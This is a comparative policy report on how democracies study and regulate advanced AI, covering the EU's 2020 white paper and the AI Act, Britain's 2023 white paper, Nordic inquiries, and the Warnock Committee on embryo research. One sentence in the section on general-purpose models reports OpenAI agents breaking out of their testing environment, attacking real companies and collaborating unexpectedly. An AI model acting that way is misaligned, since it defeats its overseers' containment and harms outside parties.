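# White papers, expert inquiries, parliamentary inquiries and standing commissions as ways for democracies to govern advanced AI

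## The four kinds of body and what advanced AI demands of them

White papers, expert inquiries, parliamentary inquiries and standing commissions are four ways for a democracy to study a subject before legislating, and sometimes instead of legislating. Governments and parliaments used them on embryo research in the 1980s, later on genetic modification and climate change, and since about 2018 on artificial intelligence. They differ in who conducts the study, whether those people can force anyone to hand over documents, and whether ministers must respond to them.

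### Who appoints them, who sits on them and who must reply

A white paper is a government document that sets out intended policy before legislation, often for consultation. In Britain, civil servants draft it with ministers and the Cabinet approves it, though some white papers never lead to a law, according to *White Paper*, a reference page on Politics.co.uk. A green paper often comes first, which the UK Parliament's *About Command Papers* describes as a consultation document. Nobody outside government helps draft the white paper, and officials have no power to compel evidence for it, so they work from what they know, what they commission and what people choose to send in. Some white papers include a draft bill, according to the UK Parliament's *White Papers*, so that affected groups can argue about actual clauses. People outside government can respond, but ministers decide how much to change.

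Companies, think tanks and campaign groups also call their own papers "white papers", but these do not commit any government to anything. This report does not use the term in that sense.

An expert inquiry is a temporary panel of specialists whom ministers appoint to investigate a question. Ministers also write its terms of reference, which set what it may examine and when it must report. The best-documented British type is the public inquiry, which usually looks back at a disaster or scandal and so is an imperfect guide to inquiries about a technology. According to the Institute for Government's *Public inquiries*, judges or former judges have chaired 64% of those launched since 1990. An inquiry under the Inquiries Act 2005 can compel testimony and documents, but a non-statutory one cannot unless ministers convert it midway, as they did with the inquiry into the Post Office's Horizon computer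 system. Statutory inquiries have taken twice as long on average, but ministers probably keep them for harder subjects, so the powers may not be the cause. The Act does not require ministers to respond to the recommendations.

In Commonwealth countries the grandest form of expert inquiry is the royal commission, which the Crown appoints on ministers' advice and which can usually compel evidence. New Zealand has three tiers of statutory inquiry, and according to the Institute for Government's *Public inquiry reform in New Zealand*, all three have the same legal powers. They differ in who appoints them (a minister for the lowest tier, the Governor-General for public inquiries and royal commissions) and who receives the report. Britain has largely moved away from royal commissions, though the House of Commons Library still lists them among the alternatives to a statutory inquiry.

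In a parliamentary inquiry, a committee of legislators investigates a subject, takes evidence and reports to its parliament. The committee can often choose its own subject, so it doesn't depend on a minister's terms of reference. In Sweden's parliament, the Riksdag, the make-up of a committee usually reflects the balance of the parties, and members who lose the argument can attach written reservations to the report, according to the Riksdag's *Makes laws*. Most witnesses come by invitation. The House of Commons' investigating committees, called select committees, have a formal power to send for people and papers but weak means of enforcing it, while committees of the US Congress can issue subpoenas. By convention, the British government replies to a select committee within two months with a government response, the formal document in which ministers accept or reject a body's recommendations.

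A standing commission is a permanent public body, usually set up by statute, that advises on or monitors one subject. Ministers normally appoint its members, mostly specialists, for fixed terms. Unlike an inquiry, it keeps its staff and files after a report comes out. The founding act determines what information the commission can demand and can also oblige ministers to reply, as the UK's Climate Change Act does for the Climate Change Committee's progress reports.

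### One after another: Norway and Sweden

A government can treat these bodies as rivals and pick one. Norway and Sweden routinely run several of them in sequence.

For a major Norwegian law, the government generally appoints an expert committee, which delivers a report with a draft bill to the ministry, according to *Legislation*, a guide from the Norwegian parliament (the Storting). According to Sustainable Governance Indicators' *Consensus-Building*, a comparative assessment of governments, the committee typically has 10 to 15 members, who sit in a personal capacity, and usually a secretariat of ministry staff. Many of the reports appear as Official Norwegian Reports, a series that the Storting's *Parliamentary procedure in text* translates as "green papers", although outside experts write them. The Norwegian Government's *Official Norwegian Reports* lists recent ones on gene technology,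 privacy and the state pension fund. The ministry then invites comments for at least six weeks, and normally three months, before sending the Storting either a bill or a white paper. A standing committee, made up of legislators, examines the text. The whole chamber votes on a bill twice, at least three days apart, and a third time if the second vote goes differently from the first.

Sweden's version is similar, with some 200 inquiries usually in progress at once. The Government Offices of Sweden's *Committees* says that politicians sometimes sit beside the experts, which lets the opposition follow a reform from an early stage. Agencies, interest groups and members of the public then get at least three months to comment, and if many of the replies are hostile the government may drop the idea. The government should also send any bill with important consequences for citizens to the Council on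 Legislation, a step that the Government Offices of Sweden's *Swedish legislation* places between the consultation and the parliamentary stage. The Council, made up of judges from the two highest courts, is a permanent advisory body, but it covers all law instead of one subject, and ministers can ignore it. Öhberg, Rickne and colleagues (2026), in *The Swedish Riksdag and Democracy*, report that the government of the day had drawn particularly extensive and serious criticism from the Council.

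Sweden's adaptation to the European Union's AI Act is a recent example of the pace, even where the main law already exists. The Act applies directly in every member state, but Sweden still had to decide which authorities would enforce it and how to handle penalties, as the law firm Setterwalls explained in *A brief update on Sweden's adaptations to the AI Act* (2025). The inquiry on these questions, Utredningen om AI-förordningen (2025), was separate from Sweden's AI Commission and had 5 specialists, 18 experts and 3 secretaries. It worked for just under ten months and presented its proposals on 6 October 2025. The finance ministry's list of bodies to consult, Finansdepartementet's *Betänkandet Anpassningar till AI-förordningen* (2025), is dated 11 November and includes Amazon's Swedish company and the municipality of Borgholm. The National Board of Trade replied on 23 February 2026, twenty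 weeks after the inquiry reported. In *Remiss av SOU 2025:101, betänkandet Anpassningar till AI-förordningen* (Kommerskollegium, 2026), the board supported a single coordinating authority for market surveillance but asked for clearer rules on how the coordination would work.

Parliaments can vote quickly. In an emergency the Riksdag can decide on a government bill three days after receiving it, and it made several fast-track decisions during the Covid-19 pandemic. Study and consultation take up most of the time in the Nordic sequence, so a government in a hurry will be tempted to cut them.

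### Decades of law, months of facts

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as people, though definitions vary. In a study from the research organisation RAND called *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*, Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) use a narrower definition that counts only economically useful work. They think it plausible that AGI in this sense will emerge between 2030 and 2040 or even earlier, with substantial uncertainty.

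Whichever date turns out right, governments will be dealing with the effects on jobs, security and the distribution of power for decades. The laws and public bodies needed to handle them take years to build, and the preliminary study alone can take up much of that time. A Norwegian committee took more than 19 months to study a fairly narrow subject, AI in higher education. The government appointed its nine members on 21 March 2025 with a deadline of 1 October 2026, as Digi.no's *Regjeringen med eget utvalg for KI i høyere utdanning* reported, and its findings appeared on 6 November 2026 as Kunnskapsdepartementet's *Kunstig intelligens i høyere utdanning* (2026).

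| Inquiry | Time to report | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UK public inquiries launched since 1990 and completed | just over 3 years on average | Institute for Government |
| New Zealand royal commissions | 20 months on average | Institute for Government |
| New Zealand public inquiries | 18 months on average | Institute for Government |
| New Zealand government inquiries | 10 months on average | Institute for Government |
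| Norwegian committee on AI in higher education | nearly 20 months | Kunnskapsdepartementet |
| Swedish inquiry on the EU's AI Act | just under 10 months | Utredningen om AI-förordningen |

AI changes a great deal over similar periods. According to METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, the best models in March 2024 could complete software tasks of roughly 4 minutes with about a 50% success rate. By February 2026 the figure was 12 hours, a 180-fold increase in 23 months, which is well under the average length of a British public inquiry. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a planning document from Britain's Government Office for Science, cites these figures but warns that they do not imply equal autonomy in other work.

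The pace may have increased since. METR worked at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its findings on 5 November. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI's help with the research. The true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). On Anthropic's own benchmark index, the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, or roughly two years of progress in one, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* put it. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the gain in messier work. Even at the earlier pace, though, a panel that reported after three years would have been describing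 systems that nobody at the frontier still used, so the case for quicker inquiries does not depend on the doubling.

Britain's Government Office for Science drew up a set of AI scenarios in 2023, published them in April 2025 and replaced them in June 2026. Staff reviewing the old set judged that its main uncertainties were still the right ones: how capable AI would become, who would control it and whether it would stay safe. They kept these with small changes but entirely rewrote the supporting evidence. A body that studies advanced AI can likewise expect to replace its answers regularly, though its questions may hold for many years.

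### Evidence in private and foreign hands

METR's findings also depended on information that outsiders cannot see. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI) that someone who looked only at released models could have argued that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump. Counting the unreleased models reveals the acceleration. METR judged that Anthropic's public risk report of August had understated this acceleration, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

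METR had access because Anthropic invited it. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so readers have to take a good deal on trust. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, defended the redactions by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster. The second argument is serious and would apply equally to a public inquiry, because a body with the power to demand such evidence would also need to be able to keep it secret. In October Anthropic gave six METR employees access broadly comparable to that of its own risk staff, with a right to publish subject to limited redactions, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. This is much more access than outsiders usually get, but it still depends on Anthropic's consent.

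For most democracies, the companies are also foreign. A United Nations scientific panel found that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China 15%, and that companies from those two countries develop almost all leading general-purpose models, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks*. An inquiry in Oslo may struggle to compel a company in San Francisco, even with every power that Norwegian law can give it. In September 2026, Norway's prime minister and Finland's president proposed an international institution to set standards and help with verification, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Domestic reform can also miss private developers. Britain's proposed Hillsborough Law would oblige public bodies and officials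 to assist even non-statutory inquiries, but the duty would not extend to other organisations.

### Experts who disagree

People with good information disagree about how soon advanced AI will arrive and how dangerous it is. Mowshowitz noted that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. The British scenarios range from a slowdown, in which AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks by 2030, to a take-off, in which it outperforms experts at virtually all of them. The Government Office for Science declined to say how likely each scenario was. On the danger, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down. OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed him, but Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia and President Trump did not.

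This makes the choice of members unusually important, since a minister who picks the panel may in effect decide its conclusion. It also strains the Nordic division of labour, in which experts try to agree on the facts and the consequences of each option, and politicians choose among the options. Experts may not agree on the facts about advanced AI. And a computer scientist's vote should count no more than anyone else's in deciding how much risk a country should accept for how much benefit.

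### Five tests

Speed is the first test, because advice can be out of date before anyone acts on it. Four dates are enough to measure it: when a body was set up, when it reported, when it got a response and when a law passed. Negele and colleagues want their proposed European report on preparing for AGI within six months. On 13 November 2026, Norway announced a "fast-working" expert group on AI and national security and gave rapid development as a reason (Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet, *Skal vurdere konsekvensen av KI for grunnleggende sikkerhetsinteresser*, 2026).

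Because private labs develop advanced AI, a body examining it needs access to evidence the labs hold. The body's statutory powers are one sign of that access, but a better one is whether it has obtained unpublished material from a developer, and whether the developer was compelled to provide it or did so voluntarily.

A body's expertise and independence need to be judged together, since its members may know the technology well because they work for AI companies. The relevant evidence is who the members are, what interests they have, who chose them, who employs the secretariat, and whether the body has ever told its own government something unwelcome.

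Democratic mandate matters because part of the dispute is about how much risk is acceptable. The signs of a mandate are that elected politicians appointed the body, sat on it or voted on its advice, and that the public had a real chance to comment.

Durability is the ability to last and to revise advice, and temporary bodies start at a disadvantage. During the inquiry into the Grenfell Tower fire, Britain had five prime ministers, and the responsible department had seven secretaries of state (McKee, Pannell and Norris, *Public inquiries*, 2025). Sir Brian Langstaff, chair of the Infected Blood Inquiry, kept it open after his final report to monitor how ministers responded to it. He could do this only because his terms of reference happened to cover the government's response. The test of any body's durability is whether it has survived a change of government and whether it has ever published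 advice correcting its earlier advice.

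## White papers: the European Union in 2020 and the United Kingdom in 2023

The European Commission published a white paper on AI in February 2020, and the British government published one in March 2023. The Commission's paper led to the EU's AI Act. Britain still has no AI law, although its government accepted in early 2024 that it would eventually need one.

In principle, the British government could turn a white paper into law more easily than the European Commission could. The Commission is the EU's executive and proposes nearly all EU laws, but it needs the elected European Parliament and the Council, where ministers of the member states sit, to pass them. A British government with a majority in the House of Commons can normally pass the proposals in its white paper if it still supports them.

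### Seven requirements and a test for high risk

The European process began in June 2018, when the Commission appointed a High-Level Expert Group on AI, made up of 52 people from universities, companies and civil society. In April 2019 the group published guidelines for trustworthy AI, which set out seven requirements: human oversight, technical safety, privacy, transparency, fairness, social and environmental wellbeing, and accountability. The guidelines were not binding, but more than 350 organisations tested the accompanying checklist in the second half of 2019. According to the European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), their feedback showed that existing law already reflected several of the requirements but did not specifically cover transparency, traceability or human oversight in many sectors. The Commission could therefore identify gaps before proposing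 to fill them, because the group had written something concrete enough for organisations to test. The group finished its work in the summer of 2020.

The European Commission published its white paper on 19 February 2020. Its central proposal was to put binding rules only on "high-risk" uses of AI. To count as high-risk, a use had to be in a sector where significant risks were likely, such as healthcare, transport or energy, and had to be risky itself. Software that schedules hospital appointments would normally be exempt, even though healthcare is a risky sector, because a flaw in it would not do enough harm to justify a law. The use of AI for recruitment or for remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, for instance by their faces) would count as high-risk in any sector.

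High-risk systems would have to meet requirements on training data, record-keeping, information for users, accuracy and human oversight, with extra conditions for biometric identification. They would have to be checked for compliance before going on sale, as many physical products already are in the EU. Companies based outside the EU would face the same checks. Companies whose systems were not high-risk could apply for a voluntary quality label.

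The European Commission accepted public comments on its AI white paper until 14 June 2020, almost four weeks longer than it had first planned. Its *Public consultation on the AI White Paper* (2020) reports 1,215 replies to the questionnaire and slightly more than 400 position papers. Of the respondents, 42% wanted a new law, another 33% thought existing law might have gaps, and only 3% considered existing law fully sufficient. Only 11% of large companies wanted new legislation, compared with 41% of small and medium-sized firms and 56% of individual citizens. Because people chose whether to reply, these figures don't measure public opinion, but they do show that the Commission heard from more than the companies it meant to regulate.

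The official report on the public consultation gives conflicting figures on support for limiting the rules to high-risk uses, which was the central part of the plan. The text gives 43% in favour and 31% against, but the chart reverses them. The text is probably right, since 55% of businesses and 39% of citizens were in favour, and an overall figure of 31% would be hard to reach from there.

### What survived into the AI Act

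The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, 14 months after the white paper. It kept much of the paper's content, including the checks before sale and the application to foreign companies, and made each of the five general requirements an article of the Act.

The draft dropped the two-part test and instead listed the uses that counted as high-risk, in fields such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement. It also counted AI built into products that EU safety law already covered. Academics and civil society groups had complained in the consultation that a simple split between high and low risk was too crude, and the draft had more levels. It would ban some practices and would give chatbots and deepfakes lighter duties of disclosure.

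The white paper had not proposed any bans. In the consultation, 28% of respondents and 55% of individual citizens wanted to prohibit remote biometric identification in public places, and the draft prohibited the police from using it in real time, with exceptions. The consultation may not have been the reason, because Germany's Data Ethics Commission had already recommended a five-level scale ending in a complete ban, and the white paper had cited that recommendation. The draft reduced the voluntary label to a provision on voluntary codes of conduct. Half of the respondents had liked the idea of a label, though the written comments leaned against it.

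### General-purpose models

The Commission's approach made sense for a system built to do one job, but it works badly for a general-purpose model, which can do many tasks and which other companies build products on. The same model may write code, answer medical questions and sort job applications, so it belongs to no single sector, and its developer often doesn't know what customers will use it for.

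The white paper also described how AI works in a way that is now outdated. The Commission wrote that developers largely define and constrain the behaviour of AI products, and that "Humans determine and programme the goals". Developers of large language models train a model rather than write its behaviour directly. They then test it to find out what it does, and the results sometimes surprise them. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reports that in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of their testing environment, attacked real companies and collaborated in ways that their creators had not anticipated.

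The Commission's account of AI began to go out of date almost at once. OpenAI described GPT-3, the large language model from which ChatGPT descends, in May 2020, while the consultation was still open. It released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, 19 months after the draft Act, which had no rules for such models. The Council had already been working on the problem, but ChatGPT made it urgent. Parliament added duties for the developers of these models to its version in June 2023, and the final deal that December had a separate chapter on the models.

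Under that chapter, every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, with some exemptions for open-source models. If training took more than 10^25 calculations, the law presumes that the model poses "systemic" risks, and its developer must also assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. A scientific panel of independent experts can alert the regulator to dangerous models. These rules depart from the idea of regulating by sector and use, because they depend on what a model is and how much computing power went into it.

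The slow pace of lawmaking helped. If Parliament and the Council had finished in 18 months, they would have passed an AI Act with little, if anything, that covered ChatGPT. The Commission also deserves some credit for writing in 2020 that the rules must leave room for further developments, and that systems which keep learning might need repeated checks. But it had not worked out what to do if it had chosen the wrong basic unit of regulation.

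### In force, then postponed

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, nearly four and a half years after the white paper. Its bans applied from February 2025 and its rules for general-purpose models from August 2025. The high-risk rules, the part designed in the white paper, were due to apply from 2 August 2026.

The rules for high-risk AI did not take effect on the original date. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone them in a package called the Digital Omnibus. TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* reported that Henna Virkkunen, the responsible vice-president, said the technical standards and guidelines companies needed in order to comply were not ready. American and European technology firms had also lobbied for looser rules, and both factors probably contributed to the delay. The IT lawyer Joerg Heidrich thought that companies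 could not in practice have met the original date, according to The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity*. The dependence on technical standards is a weakness that goes back to the 2020 white paper, which suggested leaving the details to them.

The European Parliament approved the changes on 16 June 2026, the date on its press release *AI Act* (2026). The Council followed on 29 June, according to Pala's *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations* (2026). The amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the deadline it postponed. Most high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027, and AI built into products such as medical devices and toys has until 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

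Besides introducing delays, the amendment banned, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that make intimate images of real people without their consent. It also gave the AI Office, the Commission's own AI regulator, more power over certain systems built on general-purpose models and those inside very large online platforms. For these systems, the Office can now demand information, carry out inspections and fine a company up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day an infringement continues. The law that grew out of the white paper thus lets a public body compel evidence from some of the world's largest AI companies, a power officials lacked when they prepared the paper.

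Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar who thinks that the Act overregulates, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the changes are more cosmetic than real and that Brussels has merely gained time. Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, which is less critical, confirms that the substance of the high-risk rules is almost the same as before. As a result, the rules that the Commission did not foresee in 2020 have come into application before most of those that it planned.

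### Britain's five principles and no new law

Britain took longer to produce a white paper. It published a ten-year National AI Strategy in September 2021 and a paper proposing six principles for regulators in July 2022, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023). More than 130 organisations and individuals commented on the principles. The UK government's white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), appeared on 29 March 2023.

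By then ministers had merged two of the principles, leaving five:

- safety, security and robustness
- appropriate transparency and explainability
- fairness
- accountability and governance
- contestability and redress, meaning that people can challenge a harmful decision

Existing regulators would apply the UK white paper's principles in their own fields. The data protection regulator would look at personal data, for example, and the financial regulator at credit scoring. Ministers argued that the same chatbot technology needs different treatment in an online clothes shop and in medical diagnosis, and that regulators who already know each field can best judge the difference. They rejected a new AI regulator because they thought it would cause confusion. A central team in government would watch for risks that no regulator covered.

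None of this needed a new law, and ministers did not want one at first because they feared that rigid requirements would hold back innovation and soon go out of date. They expected to give regulators a legal duty to have "due regard" to the principles later, if Parliament had time for it, but would drop the plan if monitoring showed that the voluntary version worked.

The British white paper came out two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, so the government could consider large language models in a way the Commission could not in 2020. Ministers acknowledged that such models were unlikely to fall within any single regulator's remit, which is a serious problem for a plan that relies on existing regulators. They still thought it "premature" to take specific action. They did suggest monitoring the computing power used in training, perhaps with a legal duty to report models above a certain size.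 The EU enacted a version of that idea, but Britain did not. The white paper also mentioned AGI in a passage on high-impact, low-probability existential risks, which the central team would monitor.

### The bill that did not come

The government gave itself six months to respond to the consultation, issue guidance to regulators and publish a roadmap, but the response took just over ten months. In the meantime, Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit and founded the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. The King's Speech of November 2023, which set out the government's plans for legislation, did not include an AI bill. This disappointed a Commons committee that had asked for one.

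The UK government changed its position on frontier developers in its response of 6 February, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024). Less than a year earlier, it had considered specific action premature. It now wrote that every country would "ultimately" need some mandatory measures, and made a case for binding requirements on the few companies developing the most capable general-purpose systems. It gave no date for legislation and promised to legislate only when confident that doing so was right.

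The Conservatives lost the election that July. Labour's manifesto had promised binding regulation for the "handful of companies" developing the most powerful models. Hansen quotes this promise in *Burnham, neoliberalism and AI* and urges the party to return to it. The new government's first King's Speech, also in July 2024, was vaguer and said ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". According to Computer Weekly's opinion piece *The upcoming King's Speech* (March 2026), a draft bill expected at the end of 2024 did not appear, and neither did a consultation expected in late 2025. The King's Speech of May 2026 had no AI bill either. It offered powers to set up "sandboxes", in which companies can test new products under controlled conditions, according to Mondaq's *King's Speech 2026* (2026).

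Davé (2026), in *AI Report Card Update!*, suspects that Labour did not keep its promise because of a "Washington effect", in which American hostility to regulation made other governments cautious. This is a law firm's guess, but later events fit it. At the United Nations in September 2026, President Trump rejected any global scheme to control AI a few hours before Andy Burnham, by then Britain's prime minister, called for global standards. Hughes, in *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*, reported that the former cabinet minister Darren Jones said Britain's special access to American models was part of the reason the government would want to stay in step with the United States. In October the government was also struggling to agree on how far rules should go and even which risks they should address, according to Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier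 AI safety*.

That same month, ministers took a step towards regulation without an AI bill by adding a clause to a cybersecurity bill already before Parliament. The clause would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems (Smith, 2026, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*). This is a broader power to obtain evidence than anything in the white paper, even if it proves hard to enforce abroad.

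On 30 November 2026, Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that international principles should come before a British AI bill. He wants the G20, a group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* reports his warning of a "dangerous tipping point" as AI advances towards systems that could build themselves without human control. He is aiming for agreement at the G20 summit in November 2027, but accepted that governments might have to start on safeguards sooner. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that he conceded the cybersecurity bill does not fully deal with AI, and that there is no timetable for a bill that would.

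| Step | European Union | United Kingdom |
| --- | --- | --- |
| White paper | 19 February 2020 | 29 March 2023 |
| Report on, or response to, the consultation | November 2020 (9 months later) | 6 February 2024 (10 months later) |
| Government AI bill or draft law | 21 April 2021 (14 months) | None by December 2026 (44 months) |
| AI law in force | 1 August 2024 (53 months) | None |
| Rules for general-purpose models apply | 2 August 2025 (65 months) | None |
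| Most high-risk rules apply | 2 December 2027 (93 months, as now planned) | None |

In October 2023, forty-four months after its own white paper, the EU had no AI law either. But it had published a complete draft two and a half years earlier, and the European Parliament and the Council were close to agreeing on the final text.

### How far a white paper binds a government

Supporters of white papers argue that these documents publicly commit a government to a plan and help prepare for a bill. The European case supports this argument. The Commission said what it intended to regulate and how, took comments, and then proposed a law that largely followed its plan.

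Other pressures pushed the same way, however. Proposing laws is the Commission's main job, and Ursula von der Leyen was its president both when it published the white paper and when the Act came into force. Several member states were also considering their own AI rules, and the Commission worried that 27 different regimes would break up the single market. Britain didn't have this worry because it has one national Parliament, and it has had three prime ministers from two parties since its white paper. The British text was also a much weaker commitment to begin with, and very hard to break, because it promised legislation only if monitoring showed a need and Parliament had time.

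Britain's decision to rely on existing regulators did last. In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law. The government's reply on 20 November stressed the continuing role of existing specialist regulators, Business Quarter reported. Labour ministers were restating the Conservative policy of 2023. A white paper can evidently set a country's default policy without a vote.

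### The government as its own adviser

An obvious objection to white papers is that the government writes the advice it receives. The British paper is a clear example. The UK government reported that industry had praised its "pragmatic and proportionate approach", and asked readers whether they agreed that regulators were best placed to apply the principles and government to oversee them. Respondents could disagree, but the department that wrote the paper also summarised their answers. Ministers also wanted Britain to become an "AI superpower", and nobody drafting the paper had the job of asking whether that aim conflicted with safety.

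The Commission had a similar conflict, since it set out both to promote AI and to deal with its risks. It had some protection from the expert group, which had drawn up requirements and tested them with companies beforehand, and from the Parliament and Council, which rewrote its draft. Outside criticism also had some influence in Britain, where respondents to the 2022 paper asked for stronger central coordination and the white paper provided for it. But they were commenting on a plan that ministers had already chosen, and it is easier to get a government to adjust its plan than to start again.

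### Is a light framework easier to revise?

The other main objection is that a white paper describes the technology as it stands at one date. The Commission's sector-based test is the clearest example. British ministers answered that light rules kept out of statute can be changed as the technology changes. They described AI by its ability to learn and its ability to act without constant human control, and avoided a rigid legal definition. They added that Britain's parliamentary system "reliably" allows targeted new laws when problems emerge.

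The UK government changed its position on frontier developers in ten months, whereas the EU took 32 months from its draft of the AI Act to agree on rules for general-purpose models. The EU also had to pass a new law to change some of the dates in the Act.

Britain changed only its opinion in those ten months, however, and no AI company acquired a legal duty as a result. Hughes reported that in September 2026 officials were still telling developers that they expected full visibility of new models and threatening to legislate if they did not get it, which suggests that the existing arrangements could not guarantee it. The October clause shows that Parliament can add powers to a bill already in progress, but it came three and a half years after ministers had called the system reliable.

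The EU took just over eight months to turn its proposed amendments into law, less time than the British government took to answer its own consultation. The AI Act also lets the Commission change the computing threshold for the riskiest models without a new Act, although the European Parliament and the Council can object. Light rules are easy to rewrite on paper, but to tighten them quickly a government also needs existing legal powers or a bill ready to introduce, and Britain's white paper provided neither.

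## Inquiries into biotechnology: Britain's Warnock Committee and New Zealand's Royal Commission on Genetic Modification

Britain appointed an expert committee when it first had to regulate research on human embryos, and took six years to turn the committee's report into law. New Zealand studied genetic modification in 2000 and 2001 through a royal commission, the form of inquiry that South Australia has since chosen for AI. Both governments accepted the main advice. Britain's limit on embryo research and the regulator that enforces it are still in place. New Zealand abolished the ethics council its commission had proposed, and in 2026 its politicians were still arguing about how far to loosen the rules on gene technology.

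### A committee on embryos

In July 1978 Louise Brown became the first child born through in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body. Her birth gave hope to infertile couples. IVF also let scientists keep human embryos in a laboratory and experiment on them, which no British law had provided for. The Warnock Committee's *Report of the Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology* (1984) described a sense at the time that "events were moving too fast for their implications to be assimilated".

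Ministers appointed the committee in July 1982, four years after the birth, and asked it to recommend policies and safeguards for "recent and potential developments". The chair, Mary Warnock, was a philosopher. Six of the other 15 members were doctors, and one, Anne McLaren, ran a research unit on mammalian development. The rest included lawyers, social workers and a theologian. Officials from the health department served as the committee's secretaries.

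The Warnock Committee had no power to compel evidence and doesn't seem to have needed it. Patrick Steptoe and Robert Edwards, whose work had led to the first IVF birth, both gave evidence in person. The committee also heard from the Chief Rabbi and received submissions from bodies as varied as the Trades Union Congress and the Science Fiction Foundation, along with 695 letters and submissions from the public. It regretted that it had not heard from more minority groups.

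The Warnock Committee's members disagreed about the morality of embryo research, as did the people who wrote to it. The committee did not think it could settle the question by weighing benefits against harms, because some people would object to the research however useful it was. But it found in the evidence that people generally wanted some limits. It therefore looked for a legal minimum that people with different beliefs could live under, leaving anyone free to follow a stricter standard.

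### Why fourteen days

The committee declined to say when life begins, arguing that any answer to this seemingly factual question mixes facts with moral judgements. It asked directly how people ought to treat an embryo, and concluded that an embryo should have some protection in law, though not the status of a child or an adult. A majority agreed that research could continue under licence if scientists could not achieve its purpose in another way. The committee then had to decide how long scientists could keep an embryo alive.

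An embryo develops continuously, and the Warnock Committee accepted that no one stage matters more than the others, so it could not derive a limit on embryo research from biology. It still wanted a precise limit to calm public anxiety, and the people who gave evidence had suggested several.

| Proposed limit | Days after fertilisation | Who proposed it, or why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start of implantation in the womb | about 6 | Some of the groups that gave evidence |
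| End of implantation | 11 to 13 | Medical Research Council, Royal College of Physicians |
| Fixed number of days | 14 | British Medical Association |
| Start of early neural development | 17 | Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists |
| First beginnings of the central nervous system | 22 to 23, less a few days for safety | The argument that only pain matters |

The Warnock Committee wanted it to be a crime to keep an embryo alive in the laboratory beyond 14 days. It chose that limit because of the primitive streak, a heaping-up of cells that appears on the fourteenth or fifteenth day and is the first recognisable feature of what will become the fetus. Two streaks sometimes form, and this is the last point at which identical twins can arise, so the committee took the streak to mark the start of an individual's development.

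Within that limit, a new statutory authority would license each research project and inspect the laboratories. It would be independent of government and research institutions, with many lay members and a lay chair. The committee called this by far its most urgent recommendation, because none of the other 63 could have any practical effect without it. Parliament would set the limit, which scientists could not negotiate. The authority would handle individual cases and update its guidance as science and public attitudes changed.

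### Nine votes to seven

Three groups of members published dissents. Wendy Greengross and David Davies wanted to let licensed non-profit agencies arrange surrogate pregnancies, which the majority wanted to make a crime. Madeline Carriline, John Marshall and Jean Walker opposed all experiments on embryos because they thought it wrong to create something that could become a person and then deliberately destroy it. Four members, including Greengross, accepted research on "spare" embryos left over from IVF but not the creation of embryos for research. Seven of the 16 members therefore opposed creating embryos for research, and the committee recommended allowing it by a majority of only two.

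Carriline, Marshall and Walker also predicted that any limit would erode, since some scientists were already asking for more than 14 days. Yet they signed the main report and supported a statutory licensing body, though one with a narrower role. The committee's members nearly agreed on the institution but not on what it should permit. This is a useful precedent for experts on advanced AI, who may also disagree about the dangers.

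### Six years to an Act

Hansard (1984), the official record of Parliament, shows that the government published the Warnock Committee's report on 18 July 1984 and opened a House of Lords debate on 31 October, asking peers only to "take note" of it. Ministers moved quickly on surrogacy, and by July 1985 Parliament had banned commercial surrogacy agencies, but ministers were in no hurry to legislate on embryos.

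Opponents of embryo research nearly secured a ban before the Warnock Committee's recommendations became law. Enoch Powell, a veteran backbench MP, introduced a bill that would have allowed doctors to create an embryo only to help a particular woman have a child. In February 1985 the Commons backed it by 238 votes to 66. As a private member's bill, it had little parliamentary time, and supporters of research delayed it until that time ran out. If the government had wanted the bill to pass, Britain would probably have banned embryo research within a year or so of the Warnock report.

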